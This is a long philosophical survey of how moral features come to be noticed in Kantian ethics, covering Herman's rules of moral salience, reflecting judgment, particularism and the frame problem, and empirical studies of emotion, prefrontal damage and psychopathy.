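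The last two skills are interpreting situations and foreseeing consequences. Psychologists have found that people tend to blame a person's character for conduct that is due more to her circumstances. Kant asks us to throw a "veil of philanthropy" over the faults of others, and Formosa takes this as training in interpreting their actions more generously. Examples can widen a pupil's sense of what she could do, as when Kant cites a man who refuses to perjure himself for a tyrant even under threat of torture. As for consequences, Kant noticed that help can humiliate the person who receives it. A considerate benefactor therefore shows that he is honoured when the other person accepts his help.

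Training can also go too far. Kant described a "fantastically virtuous" person who treats nothing as morally indifferent and worries about petty details. Such a person would spend the whole day on the kind of false alarms that take the nurse only a moment. A good education has to teach people which details don't matter morally, such as whether a loan is signed on a Friday.

Formosa shows that these skills fit together and that Kant cared about each of them. His evidence comes from Kant's writings, and he reports no trials in which pupils trained in these skills noticed more than untrained pupils.

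### Inherited faults

Children learn what to notice from adults who have faults of their own. Herman points out that character forms before people can reflect on it, so most reach adulthood partly disabled, reliable in some areas of life and liable to go wrong in others. It may then seem unfair to blame someone for overlooking what nobody taught them to see.

Her test case is a man whose neurotic and psychologically abusive parents left him disposed to casual cruelty. He invites people to trust him and then secretly betrays them. He takes pleasure in their distress but doesn't admit it, and he can't understand why his relationships keep failing. Given how he grew up, he can't, in a sense, do otherwise.

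Herman still holds him responsible. She argues that he probably keeps most of his promises, usually tells the truth and may be generous to strangers, so he knows what a moral reason is and can respond to one. With so much going wrong around him, he ought in time to recognise the pattern and take people's complaints seriously. Herman considers his conduct cruel as well as faulty, because he enjoys the distress he causes and his conduct therefore expresses what he himself finds good. She contrasts him with a woman who hurts people in similar ways out of obsessive anxiety, whose actions may be blameworthy but are not cruel.

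Herman compares the man to a driver who has a blind spot over her right shoulder. Other people expect her to discover it in time and to turn further round or adjust her mirrors. The blind spot, Herman writes, gives her "a task, not an excuse". The man may never be able to remake his character, but he too has a task, which is to learn which occasions tempt him and avoid them, even if that means losing spontaneity or, at the extreme, the possibility of intimate relationships. In a milder case, someone who learns that his good-natured teasing humiliates people has to stop, whether or not it seems humiliating to him.

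On Herman's view, this works because people keep a simple moral capacity even when their more refined one fails. An exhausted person who has lost all feeling for nuance can still treat someone's pain as a reason to stop what she is doing until she understands more. Similarly, people can respond to a complaint before they fully see what is wrong.

On this account, people are to blame mainly for failing to correct for a fault they have had a fair chance to discover. Herman allows that the abuser may not recognise his cruelty the first time. The argument is therefore strongest where the victims are close by and able to object. The letting agent's case is harder because the callers he turns away hang up and don't ring back, so he could go on missing the same thing for thirty years without a complaint.

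### When a whole community fails to notice

Sometimes the complaints do arrive, but everyone around the agent dismisses them. Herman discusses this in terms of "new moral facts", meaning facts that our existing principles don't easily or directly accommodate. Her examples include sexual harassment, date rape, the claims of ecosystems, and the discovery that doctors were violating their patients' autonomy by making decisions for them under weak standards of informed consent, a wrong that had been masked by confidence in an established practice.

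Herman distinguishes ignorance of moral facts from ignorance of plain facts. She writes that before 1920 no one knew that the lead in paint could harm children, but people who found out knew what to think about it. A new moral fact is more disturbing, because the wrong is often part of a way of life that decent people rely on.

Herman's longest example is a feminist argument about violent pornography. On the Kantian view, using other people for one's own ends always carries a moral risk, which institutions normally guard against. A customer can use a bank teller without worrying about this because the teller chose the job and has legal protections. According to the feminist argument, an industry that depicts the abuse of women as women makes women in general appear available for use, and so harms even those who have nothing to do with it. Herman leaves open whether this would justify censorship.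 She is interested in how a person's perception has to change to accept the claim, which includes recognizing that gender can be a morally relevant category.

Once attention shifts, Herman says, people also see things that had been "visible but not seen", such as the real violence involved in making some of this material. Consumers had presumably told themselves no story about the people on the screen, because nothing had made them feel they needed one. Herman explains this by what she calls a moral time-out, a setting such as boxing or stand-up comedy that a society marks off so that people may enjoy themselves without the usual scrutiny. A time-out is in effect the reverse of a rule of salience, since it trains people not to look.

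Adding another item to the list of things to watch for may not help. Herman describes a school that suspended a six-year-old boy over a kiss in the playground, and the many letters to the *Los Angeles Times* from people who concluded that sexual harassment was trivial. She thinks both reactions were ways to avoid thinking about something frightening. People who don't understand the point of a rule tend to enforce it wildly or reject it. To cope with new moral facts, they need access to the reasons behind their rules, and to have learned early that even their best moral understanding may have to change.

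Whether they learn this depends on their institutions. A benevolent autocrat might impose perfectly just rules, but his subjects would learn to follow them because he had issued them, and would be poorly prepared to revise them when circumstances changed. Herman similarly argues that desires often resist reason because education reached them too late. She concedes that public debate over values will never wholly remove the influence of power and privilege, and claims only that it is hard to see what could do better.

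In *The Moral Habitat* (2021), Herman extends this social side by treating duties as parts of a single system that people build and live in together. Ameriks (2022), in a review also titled *The Moral Habitat*, describes the book as building on the two earlier collections and as having an organic unity. Herman (2024), in *Duty and Deontology*, questions the usual picture of a moral agent who faces a set of options, finds out which she must choose or avoid, and is then finished until the next set. If that picture is wrong, an agent has to notice both the dangers in a proposed act and how it will affect what she and others owe later. A letting agent who found the caller a room for the night might have to think about where the caller would sleep the following week.

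### Who judges the rules?

Herman's account relies on the moral law to separate good rules of salience from bad ones, which invites an objection. Suppose a community's rules lead its members to notice debts and overlook humiliation. The moral law is supposed to show that this omission is wrong, but someone has to see that humiliation affects a person's standing as an end, and this looks like the kind of noticing the rules were meant to explain.

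A person can use the categorical imperative to test her own habits of attention as a maxim only if she already suspects what she is ignoring. The letting agent could ask whether he may make it his policy never to ask about callers' circumstances, so as to avoid having to help them. That policy fails for the same reason as the maxim of refusal. But a person who has never noticed humiliation has no such policy to examine.

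Herman's lectures contain the materials for a better reply. Nobody has to choose all the rules at once, from nothing. An adult who comes to doubt one of her rules can examine it using others she trusts. A doctor who has always been alert to lying may come to see that making decisions behind a patient's back is wrong for some of the same reasons. Very often she sees this because a patient complains. This reasoning is circular, but so is checking one witness's story against another's, and that does sometimes expose a lie.

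The reply is weaker where the original mistake concerns who counts as a person. Moral literacy starts from the distinction between persons and things, and slave-owning societies drew that distinction in the wrong place. Their members could hear an enslaved man protest without taking it as a claim on them. Herman recognizes that the boundary is contested and mentions whales and fetuses as disputed cases. Complaints can also be mistaken. Samuel Scheffler, who commented on the lectures, pointed out that the abilities people need to accept new moral claims will also help those who have to resist bad ones. An agent must be able to tell good claims from bad ones, and Herman offers no rule for doing so.

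The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks the moral law could pick out the right rules by itself. People who already have some training must choose the rules, and they will get some of them wrong. This is less damaging for human beings than it sounds, because anyone who reflects on the rules has had an upbringing and lives among others who can object. An agent with the moral law but no upbringing would have no initial rules to correct.

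## Other accounts of how moral features are noticed

Herman holds that people get their first rules of moral salience from their upbringing and can judge those rules by the moral law. Other philosophers agree that an agent has to notice moral features before testing a maxim, but they describe this noticing differently. Some doubt that the moral law can explain it, and others doubt that rules can.

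Suppose a garage owner locks a customer in his office and says she may leave once she promises to pay him 5,000 dollars. She promises, and he lets her go. She is now safe at home and probably owes him nothing, although the same words would have bound her in an ordinary sale. The locked door makes the difference, so she has to see it as bearing on what she owes, and not only as frightening. Herman's rules would alert her to the promise and the threat, but not to how the threat affects the promise.

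### Reflecting judgment

Vaccarino Bremner agrees with Herman that the categorical imperative alone can't explain moral salience, but she doesn't think the moral law explains it either. Herman relies on what Kant says about the fact of reason, our awareness of being bound by that law. In the same passage, Kant goes straight on to the formula of universal law, which he titles "Fundamental Law of Pure Practical Reason", without indicating a change of subject. By "moral law" he may therefore mean just the categorical imperative in its basic form, which tests maxims already framed. If so, the law can't also be a separate source of their content. Vaccarino Bremner is sympathetic to Herman's reading but finds too little support for it in the text.

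She turns instead to the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), where Kant distinguishes two ways of connecting a particular thing with a universal, meaning a concept, rule or law. In determining judgment, a person already has the universal and places the particular under it. In reflecting judgment, the person has only the particular and must find a universal for it. Dunn (2023), in *Reflections of Reason*, gives the example of a tree. Someone who has the concept can call the thing in front of her a tree. When she first saw one, she lacked the concept and could form it only by reflecting on that tree and, presumably, others.

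Vaccarino Bremner takes her model from Kant's discussion of living things. A naturalist starts with the maxim that nature does nothing in vain. She can't prove it, but it prompts her to ask what each part of an animal is for. She then finds parts that sustain one another, which a purely mechanical view of nature had not led her to expect. From this she forms a more specific version of the maxim, that in an organism every part is both an end and a means, and takes it into her next investigation.

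Vaccarino Bremner holds that moral maxims develop in the same way. In her example, Marisol has dinner with her friend Lamar, who has just lost his job, and talks all evening about her own career opportunities. Marisol's maxim is to share her good news with a friend. It passes Kant's test, and she may think of it as part of being a good friend. If she notices Lamar's discomfort, she may realise that "bragging" is a better description of what she has been doing. She still has the same duty of friendship, but she now knows more about what it requires.

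The garage customer could go through a similar process:

1. She starts with a maxim she already accepts, which is to do what she has promised so that people can rely on her.
2. She compares the maxim with her situation, and something doesn't fit. A lender relies on a borrower's word, but the garage owner relied on his lock.
3. She looks for a description that captures the misfit, and arrives at "a promise he forced out of me".
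4. She revises her maxim, which is now to keep her promises unless someone forced them out of her.
5. She tests the new maxim. It passes, because people could still trust freely given promises in a world where everyone acted on it.
6. She sees later cases in the light of the revised maxim. When a relative hints that she won't see her nephews again unless she promises him a loan, she hears the threat.

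In the first four steps a particular case changes the maxim, and in the last the maxim changes what she sees in a case. The process can continue. Suppose she never intended to pay, even when she made the promise. Her maxim was then to make a false promise to get out of a locked room, and it seems to fail for the same reason as the borrower's. If everyone did this, no captor would believe such promises, and hers would not get her out. A Kantian who thinks she did nothing wrong would have to revise further. Kant expected such revision in ethics, where judgment keeps supplying subordinate maxims and "one can always ask for yet another principle".

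Finding the right description can also take many people and several years. Vaccarino Bremner mentions the word "gentrification", which Ruth Glass introduced in 1964, when residents were already being displaced from parts of London. Until people had the word, they tended to overlook the practice or treat it as neutral.

Vaccarino Bremner keeps a place for principles, whereas the political theorist Hannah Arendt had come closer to doing without them. Arendt was struck that Adolf Eichmann believed he was acting on Kantian principles while he helped to organise the Nazi death camps, and she concluded that people need to judge particulars without bringing them under general rules. She took her model from Kant's account of how we judge beauty. Vaccarino Bremner replies that reflecting judgment goes beyond the particular to produce new universals.

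Herman's defenders have a reply here, because someone who has learned to listen for threats behind promises has acquired what looks very much like a rule of moral salience. Vaccarino Bremner denies that people revise their maxims by applying such a rule. She is probably right about the moment of revision, but what they have learned afterwards fits the description. Her account may therefore explain how people acquire and correct Herman's rules.

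What starts the process is less clear. The customer revises her maxim because something about the case bothers her, but Marisol could have gone home happy with her evening. Vaccarino Bremner suggests that the idea of humanity might draw Marisol's attention to Lamar's feelings. This is close to Herman's view that features deserve attention when they bear on treating persons as ends, so the two disagree more about Kant's text than about how people notice such features.

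### Comparing an action with a rule

Dunn also thinks that practical judgment involves reflection, but unlike Herman, he reads Kant as saying that the agent reflects on an action she might perform, not on her situation. She knows through reason which types of action are right or wrong. She then needs a different ability, the power of judgment, to identify a particular act of the right type. In *Kant on Moral Feeling and Practical Judgment*, Dunn writes that a person may be "an excellent practical reasoner but a lousy practical judge".

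Applied to the customer, the procedure looks like this:

- Reason supplies the rule that one ought to keep one's promises.
- She thinks of a possible action, which is to send the garage owner 5,000 dollars on Friday. She holds it up against the rule and judges that it would be a case of keeping a promise.
- She concludes that she ought to send the money.

The second step is a determining judgment, because she has a rule and places an action under it. Dunn argues that it is also a reflecting judgment, because she has to compare the action with the rule before she can decide whether it falls under it, and the rule alone isn't enough to make that comparison.

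O'Neill holds that practical judgment is neither determining nor reflecting, because both need a particular and the act doesn't exist yet. Dunn answers that an agent can judge an act before doing it if she imagines it in enough detail. If I have promised to help a friend move house, I can judge that I ought to do it without deciding what colour shirt to wear. This seems right, and it explains why a strict rule leaves room for choice. Someone who owes a debt must pay it but can choose whether to use cash or a transfer.

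The customer, however, has reached the wrong answer. She compared the action with the rule correctly, but she had already gone wrong by thinking of the action simply as paying what she had promised. Dunn says an agent can't place the background of an action under a moral rule, but she can include parts of it in her description of the action. If the customer had thought of the action as "paying money he made me promise by locking me in", she would have had reason to doubt that the rule about promises applied. Dunn accepts that understanding one's circumstances matters for practical judgment, but his procedure starts after the agent has described the action, and by then she may already have left out details such as the locked door.

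Dunn's account is more useful for explaining how the customer decides what to do once she has noticed the threat. She may see that she owes nothing and still not know whether to ignore the owner, write to him or go to the police, so she has to compare possible actions. Dunn's account and Vaccarino Bremner's are therefore fairly compatible, and in a note to his 2026 article Dunn describes hers as a further way in which reflecting judgment contributes.

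Some defenders of rules deny that applying a rule takes any further judgment. Dunn cites the philosopher Rüdiger Bittner, who holds that someone who properly understands a rule, and recognises that the relevant circumstances obtain, already knows what to do. On this view, anyone who understood promising would know that threats undermine it. Bittner may be right that understanding a rule includes being able to apply it. But his account still requires the agent to recognise the relevant circumstances, and the customer who overlooked the significance of the lock failed to do that.

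### Brewer on unconscious maxims

So far the customer has stated her maxims to herself, but Marisol probably didn't. She was just talking, and would have had to think if someone had asked for her principle. In *Rethinking our Maxims*, Brewer (2001) argues that such cases should change what Kantians mean by a maxim.

Brewer agrees with Herman that a virtuous person needs trained patterns of awareness to recognise moral reasons and respond to them reliably. But he finds a conflict in how Kantians think about maxims. They regard a maxim as a principle that the agent consciously affirms. They also hold that nothing a person does counts as an action, or is open to moral assessment, unless it has a maxim. Together, these claims imply that whatever people do without consciously affirming a principle is not an action and is not open to moral assessment. This rules out far too much, since most of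 us would think worse of a man who sneers at a waiter out of habit, and better of a woman who moves along a bench to make room for a stranger on crutches, even though neither of them affirms a principle.

Brewer's solution is to drop the requirement that a person consciously affirm her maxims. On this view, maxims are rooted in emotions and desires that her upbringing has shaped. Her characteristic emotions and desires therefore help determine what her maxims are, and so how much praise her actions deserve. Suppose the garage customer grew up ashamed of debt and sends the money on Friday without thinking. Brewer would say she still has a maxim, perhaps to pay whatever anyone says she owes so that the shame will stop.

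This makes the formula of universal law harder to use, because an agent can test a maxim only if she knows what it is. A person who has consciously affirmed a principle can state it. But the customer might sincerely report that her maxim is to keep her word, and find that it passes, while she is really acting on the maxim about shame. Kantians can answer Anscombe by saying that the test applies to the maxim a person really acts on, but if Brewer is right, that maxim may be hard to find. It may not even have one correct wording. The same shame could motivate "pay whatever anyone says I owe" or "pay whatever an angry man demands", and one might pass the test while the other fails.

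The customer also can't test a maxim before acting if she acts without thinking, so for much of what people do, the test could only help them examine themselves afterwards. Even then, she can give up a policy as soon as it fails the test, but she can't simply decide to stop being ashamed. Brewer acknowledges that his view raises questions about what people are responsible for and why.

A Kantian could weaken the requirement of conscious affirmation. Perhaps an agent needn't have her maxim in mind when she acts, as long as she would recognise it as hers if asked. The man who sneers might admit, when pressed, that he thinks waiters deserve no better. His sneer would then have a maxim, and he could test it. Kant's definition already allows a person's inclinations and ignorance to shape her maxim, so a Kantian can accept much of what Brewer says about desire.

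This reply works better for the sneering man than for the letting agent, who took a plea for help as a remark about moving dates. The agent would honestly deny that his maxim was to refuse someone in need. Either he had no such maxim or he had one that he can't recognise, and the weaker requirement rules out the second. Kantians have no agreed account of maxims that would settle the matter. Dunn cites a survey by Rob Gressis that found at least eight accounts.

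### Noticing without rules

Tsu, who objected that Herman's rules leave out yellow shoelaces, thinks people can notice moral features without any rules. He draws on the philosopher John McDowell. On this view, people who grow up in a form of life, meaning a set of shared practices, learn to recognise moral salience in much the same way as they learn to tell an appeal from an explanation. McDowell suggests that morally salient things may have nothing in common describable in non-moral terms. A list of them might include a lie, a bruise, a locked door and a pair of shoelaces, and nobody could tell from it what to add next. If salience is shapeless in this sense, nobody could state a general rule for recognising it.

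Tsu mainly argues against the claim, which he attributes to Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, that a manageable set of rules with all their exceptions written in governs the moral perception of wise people. For the garage customer, the rule would be that a promise is a reason to act unless it was coerced. Tsu points out that this exception has exceptions, since you should keep a promise not to harm innocent people even if I forced you to make it. The rule also needs clauses for immoral promises, foolish promises to oneself, and promises that the other person has asked the promisor not to keep. McKeever and Ridge could shorten it to "unless there is a good explanation why not", but particularists already accept rules of thumb like that.

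An agent who relied on the long version would need to check every exception before she could trust what she saw. Tsu connects this with the frame problem, which in artificial intelligence is the difficulty of picking out the relevant facts without first examining endless irrelevant ones. In a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot has to remove a time bomb from a wagon before pulling the wagon out of a room. The bomb goes off while the robot is still working out which facts matter. People usually do much better. Tsu says that when he promised to meet his wife for dinner, he never thought to check whether she had coerced him. He infers that people don't check such exceptions even unconsciously.

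He turns to connectionism to explain what they do instead. The philosopher Paul Churchland had used it to support particularism. A connectionist network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Training on examples adjusts these strengths until the network responds correctly, without anyone giving it an explicit rule. According to Churchland, the brain works like this and learns prototypes, which are clusters of features that typical cases mostly share. The customer has heard of many threats, and the scene in the office resembles the typical ones closely enough to strike her as extortion, even though the owner had no weapon and never raised his voice.

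In a reply that Tsu discusses, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that people with finite minds couldn't learn to apply moral concepts to endlessly many new cases unless those cases shared some pattern. They suggest that a prototype is a long "or" statement: something is morally salient if it has feature c₁ or c₂ or c₃, and so on. Tsu objects that typical cases have many of these features together, and that an "or" statement can't explain why some cases are more typical than others. For example, an armed robbery is a more typical threat than a relative's hint about nephews.

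Jackson, Pettit and Smith could replace the "or" statement with a formula that scores each case by its similarity to the prototype and counts cases above a certain score as salient. A trained network computes a definite function of its inputs, so in that sense there is a pattern. But the formula might be too complicated for anyone to learn or follow. Tsu can still say that people don't use rules to perceive what is salient, although he hasn't shown that their perceptions follow no pattern.

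Andy Clark, another philosopher Tsu answers, accepts connectionism but thinks people need moral rules to solve problems together. In his example, Muslim parents want their daughter excused from school events that involve physical closeness to boys, and the head teacher would rather let the girl decide. Clark says the parents and head teacher have to begin by stating the principles behind their positions. Tsu replies that they could equally well tell a story or describe their own circumstances. That seems true, but it doesn't make principles useless to them. Tsu also allows that rules summarising past judgments help when there is no time to deliberate.

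The frame problem is a strong objection to McKeever and Ridge's rules but a weaker one to Herman's, which have no lists of exceptions to check. McKeever and Ridge can reply that wise people are reliable despite their limited minds, which would be mysterious if anything might matter. Tsu answers that only a few morally relevant features are present on any one occasion, and that an experienced art critic reliably spots what matters in a painting even though almost anything could matter in some painting. The critic example shows that people can pick out what matters, but it doesn't explain how the customer in the garage office could pick out the lock from among the calendar, the fan and the smell of oil. The best explanation Tsu offers is training on examples.

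That explanation is hard to reconcile with his claim that the frame problem affects artificial intelligence but not people. The robot in the story gets stuck because it works through explicit rules. If networks avoid the problem by learning from examples, an artificial network might avoid it too.

Another difficulty concerns people who were badly trained. Dancy wrote that "for us it is probably too late" to acquire the right sensitivity, and McDowell says that someone with the wrong upbringing would need something like a conversion. Vaccarino Bremner considers this a serious weakness in particularism, because it gives people no ordinary way to criticise what they have learned to see. Tsu points out that people's rules may also come from their local culture. This is a fair answer to someone who only replaces trained perception with inherited rules. But on Vaccarino Bremner's account, people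 can use principles to question what they see and cases to question their principles, and Tsu offers nothing comparable.

### What an agent needs in order to notice well

According to Vaccarino Bremner, an agent must be prepared to revise her maxims and able to tell when a case doesn't fit them. Kant recommended thinking for oneself, thinking in the position of everyone else, and thinking consistently, and Merritt argues that these form a single ideal. All three would help Marisol, who has to consider the evening from Lamar's point of view and then recognise that her behaviour conflicts with her own idea of friendship.

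Dunn's agent has to be able to imagine possible actions and needs practice in judging them. Practice in one field doesn't carry over to another, and Dunn sees no reason to expect a doctor who is good at diagnosing pneumonia to be especially good at telling whether a remark is a lie. Kant's moral education begins with pupils appraising what others have done. Merritt warns that although this sharpens their grasp of principles, it could leave them as spectators who merely wish they were good. They also have to learn to see the good they approve of in others as something to pursue themselves.

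On Brewer's view, an agent must have well-trained emotions and desires, since these help determine her maxims. To test those maxims, she also needs to know herself well.

Tsu's agent can manage without rules, but what she needs instead depends on whether Tsu follows Churchland or McDowell. If Churchland is right, she might need only enough varied examples. McDowell's form of life seems to require more, because people usually learn what an appeal is by making and answering appeals, not only by observing them. Of these accounts, only Brewer's makes emotion part of noticing from the start, although Dunn argues separately that an agent uses feeling to compare an action with a rule.

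## Whether noticing depends on feeling

Most Kantians accept that feeling helps people do their duty. Dunn thinks people also need it to judge which actions their duty requires. If feeling only moves people to act, an agent that felt nothing might still notice everything that mattered but not be moved to act on it. If feeling also shows people what matters, such an agent would miss some of it.

### What Kant says about moral feeling and sympathy

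In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:399–403), Kant lists four natural capacities that make a person receptive to duty: moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour, and respect for oneself. He says nobody has a duty to acquire these capacities, because a person who lacked them could have no duties at all. People who have them can only cultivate them.

Moral feeling is the susceptibility to feel pleasure when one's action agrees with duty and displeasure when it conflicts with duty. Kant thinks that in every choice, a person thinks of a possible action, feels pleasure or displeasure at it or its effects, and then acts. Moral feeling differs from other feelings because it comes after the thought of the moral law, not before. Kant says that someone without moral feeling would be "morally dead", and his humanity would dissolve into mere animality.

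The other capacities are closely related to moral feeling. Conscience holds a person's duty up to him and acquits or condemns him, which affects his moral feeling. Love can't be commanded, though people owe one another help whether or not they love one another. The law within a person forces from him a feeling of respect for himself. As *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect* points out, Kant had earlier identified moral feeling with respect for the law, but in this passage he treats the two in separate subsections.

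Kant refuses to call moral feeling a moral sense. We perceive objects through a sense such as sight, whereas moral feeling, like all pleasure and displeasure, is subjective and "supplies no knowledge". He seems to flatly deny that feeling shows anyone what matters.

His later discussion of sympathy makes the denial less clear. Kant says that people have a duty to cultivate their natural sympathy (6:456–457). They should seek out the places where poor people lack necessities, and should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful feelings. He adds that nature gave us sympathy to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish.

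*Kant on Rational Sympathy* (Vilhauer, 2024) traces Kant's distinction between natural and rational sympathy through two of his books and three sets of lecture notes, dating from 1775 to 1798. Natural sympathy spreads indiscriminately from person to person, like warmth or an infectious disease, and Kant did not want people to sympathise this way. In rational sympathy, a person chooses to imagine herself in someone else's place, guided by what the other has told her, until she feels something like what the other feels. Kant says only rational sympathy is a duty.

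Natural sympathy can mislead. In Herman's example, an onlooker sees a thief struggling with heavy loot and, moved by sympathy, helps him. Kant mentions a judge who feels so sorry for the person in front of him that he fails to pass a just sentence. Vilhauer suggests that strong sympathy can also make people fix on one detail of another's situation and exaggerate how much it affects her happiness. Similarly, the man in Kant's example who is in a rage over a broken dish has lost sight of how little the dish matters to his life.

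### Feeling as a motive

Dunn cites the philosopher Oliver Sensen, who distinguishes three roles that feeling might have in Kant's ethics. It might be the foundation of morality, a means of knowing right from wrong, or a motive for doing what is right. Kant certainly rejects the first, since he grounds the moral law in reason. Sensen thinks Kant also rejects the second, because feelings vary from person to person. That would leave feeling only as a motive.

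The passage on sympathy fits this reading well. If sympathy does what the thought of duty might not accomplish, then the thought of duty is presumably already present and needs support. Paytas, in *Rational Beings with Emotional Needs*, quotes Kant as saying that we should use sympathetic feelings "as a means of promoting active and rational benevolence", which also suggests that the benevolent person knows her aim. She visits the sickroom to strengthen the feelings that will lead her to do more.

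Kant's best-known example in the *Groundwork* supports the same conclusion. A man who used to help people out of sympathy is so weighed down by grief that other people's troubles no longer move him. He drags himself out of this state and helps from duty alone, and Kant says that his action has genuine moral worth for the first time. The man has lost his sympathy but can evidently still tell who needs help.

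The example of the grieving man is weaker than it looks, because he has had years of practice. He learned what distress looks like before his grief, when he still cared about it. Nothing in the story suggests that someone who had never felt sympathy would find the same people to help. Vilhauer also doubts that the man has lost all his sympathy. Kant distinguished in his lectures between cold-bloodedness, the absence of overpowering emotion, and frigidity, the absence of any feeling for how others are doing. The grieving man may only be cold-blooded.

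### Feeling as a way of noticing

The case for the other reading starts from how little time people have. The letting agent had a few seconds to notice that his caller had nowhere to sleep. He might have worked it out if someone had asked him to list what she had told him, but nobody did. Formosa argues that emotions can alert us to morally relevant features as events unfold, and that someone who hasn't cultivated sympathy may not notice another person's suffering. He quotes Nancy Sherman's description of emotions as "modes of attention" that help us track what is morally salient.

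On this view, visiting a sickroom trains the visitor's attention as well as her will. An official report could give her the number of patients and their complaints, but it would be less likely to make her notice a tremor in someone's voice on the telephone later. Kant doesn't say this, and his remark that moral feeling supplies no knowledge counts somewhat against it. But a feeling can direct a person's attention without being knowledge, much as a sudden noise can make her turn round and see what has fallen.

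Someone who favours the first reading can accept much of this. If sympathy moves people to look, and looking shows them what matters, then feeling is still a motive. A defender of the second reading might reply that this seems the wrong place to draw a line, since an agent who is never moved to look will miss things whatever we call the cause.

The disagreement then matters less than it first seems, because on either reading an agent without feelings would need some other reason to look for what is morally salient.

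Vilhauer also thinks we need sympathy to adopt other people's ends. Kant holds that we have a duty to adopt these ends, including those that matter only because somebody has chosen them. Suppose a friend wants to restore his late father's boat. If I help in order to keep him busy, my end isn't his. To share his end I have to think of it as he does, and Vilhauer argues that this requires me to imagine his point of view and what the boat makes him feel. His argument is about adopting an end, and we can often discover someone's end by asking. Still, someone who never thinks of the boat as the friend does may not realise that replacing the rudder with a cheap plastic one would upset him.

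### Dunn's argument from the regress of rules

Dunn offers the most ambitious argument that feeling belongs to judgment itself. It goes roughly as follows:

1. To apply a rule, a person must compare a possible action with it and judge whether the two fit.
2. No further rule can tell her that they fit, or Kant's regress would begin.
3. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, Kant gives this power a principle of its own, purposiveness, which broadly concerns the suitability of one thing for another. He also says that this principle governs the feeling of pleasure and displeasure.
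4. She therefore recognises the fit by feeling it.

Dunn admits that this is a reconstruction, and that Kant never explicitly describes practical judgment as involving feeling. Kant even says that we judge actions by reason and not through mere feeling. Dunn replies that reason still supplies the principle, and feeling only helps to apply it. This is also why it doesn't matter here that feelings vary. If feelings were the source of moral principles, people would have different moralities. If they only help to apply the principles, some people will judge particular cases better than others, which everyone already accepts.

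The argument is weakest at its last step, because the regress shows that a person recognises the fit without consulting a rule, but not that she feels it. Dunn says the same kind of feeling is involved when someone recognises a flower as a flower. Yet software on an ordinary phone can sort photographs of flowers, and few people think it feels anything. He could answer that the software only sorts and does not judge. In that case, feeling would be necessary for an act to count as judgment but not for getting the answer right, and an agent without feeling might still apply its principles evenly.

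The feeling could also come after the judgment. Dunn compares his view with that of J. G. Fichte, Kant's immediate successor, who wrote that a feeling of harmony reveals that the power of judgment has found what duty demands. On one interpretation of Fichte, this feeling confirms a judgment that the person has already made. The letting agent's sense that he had dealt properly with the call could have been such a feeling, but it would not have helped him, because it came after he had misheard the caller.

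### Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex

Some evidence comes from people whose emotions changed after an injury. Dunn cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who proposed that feelings associated with past outcomes steer people towards some options and away from others. Damasio relied on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. Dunn writes that these patients can understand the reasons for and against each option but can't choose one.

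Koenigs, Young, Adolphs and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements*, compared six such patients, all with injuries on both sides of the brain, with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 with no damage. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to a proposed action. In 13 of the scenarios, a person could prevent a greater harm only by doing something repellent, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill everyone in hiding. The six patients approved of such acts more often than the others did, but they gave ordinary answers to the scenarios without a moral question and rejected serious harm done for selfish reasons.

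The patients seem to have given less weight to something that horrified the other participants. They had not overlooked it, since they had read about the baby and were answering a question about smothering it. The scenario included the morally important facts and left out irrelevant details. This is an example of pre-highlighting, which means writing a test scenario so that its wording already shows which features matter morally. The study is good evidence that emotion affects verdicts on described cases, but it does not show whether the same six people would have noticed a frightened child in a crowded room.

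These patients had also grown up with healthy brains. *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Anderson et al., 1999) describes two adults who had suffered similar injuries before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly towards other people despite stable homes. They also reasoned poorly about moral problems, while patients injured as adults usually reason normally about them. Perhaps people need certain feelings to learn what matters and can then partly manage without them, as Kant's grieving man does. But two cases can't establish this, and early damage to this region affects planning and learning from punishment as well as emotion.

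### Offenders with psychopathic traits

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotion, a lack of remorse and persistent antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually measure it with a checklist, scored from 0 to 40 using an interview and official records. For many years they thought that psychopathic offenders couldn't tell moral wrongs from conventional ones. A moral wrong, such as hitting a classmate, would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, while a conventional wrong, such as talking in class, becomes acceptable with the teacher's permission.

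The belief that psychopaths do not distinguish moral from conventional wrongs owed much to a study by James Blair (1995), who compared ten psychopathic patients in British high-security hospitals with ten other patients there. The psychopathic group unexpectedly treated conventional wrongs like moral ones, saying they would be wrong even if the authorities allowed them. Blair suspected that these patients wanted to seem reformed in the hope of being released.

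In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) report a test designed to prevent this. They gave 109 prisoners with widely varying psychopathy scores a list of acts, told them that half were moral wrongs, and asked them to say which half, so condemning everything was no longer an option. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but intelligence did. Some individual components of the psychopathy score also predicted performance, so the result doesn't rule out every connection with emotion.

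A meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, found weak links between psychopathy and moral judgment. The correlations were about 0.16 for moral decisions and 0.10 for moral reasoning, so psychopathy accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in either. A systematic review by Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020) likewise found little support for the popular idea that people with high psychopathy scores have no conscience.

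These results make it hard to maintain that a person must have normal moral emotions to classify a described act as wrong. They are much weaker evidence about whether a person needs those emotions to notice a wrong. Aharoni and his colleagues told the prisoners how many of the listed acts were moral wrongs. In daily life people get no such prompt, and someone who could sort the list perfectly might still fail to notice most of the acts on it when they occurred.

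Meffert and colleagues (2013) addressed the question more directly in *Reduced Spontaneous but Relatively Normal Deliberate Vicarious Representations in Psychopathy*. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people as they watched films of hands touching, hurting or rejecting one another. When the participants simply watched, the offenders showed less activity than the others in regions that people use when they have such experiences themselves. The difference shrank markedly when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel with the people in the films. This is what one would expect if these offenders could respond to others but seldom did so unprompted, although brain activity is only indirect evidence of what a person notices.

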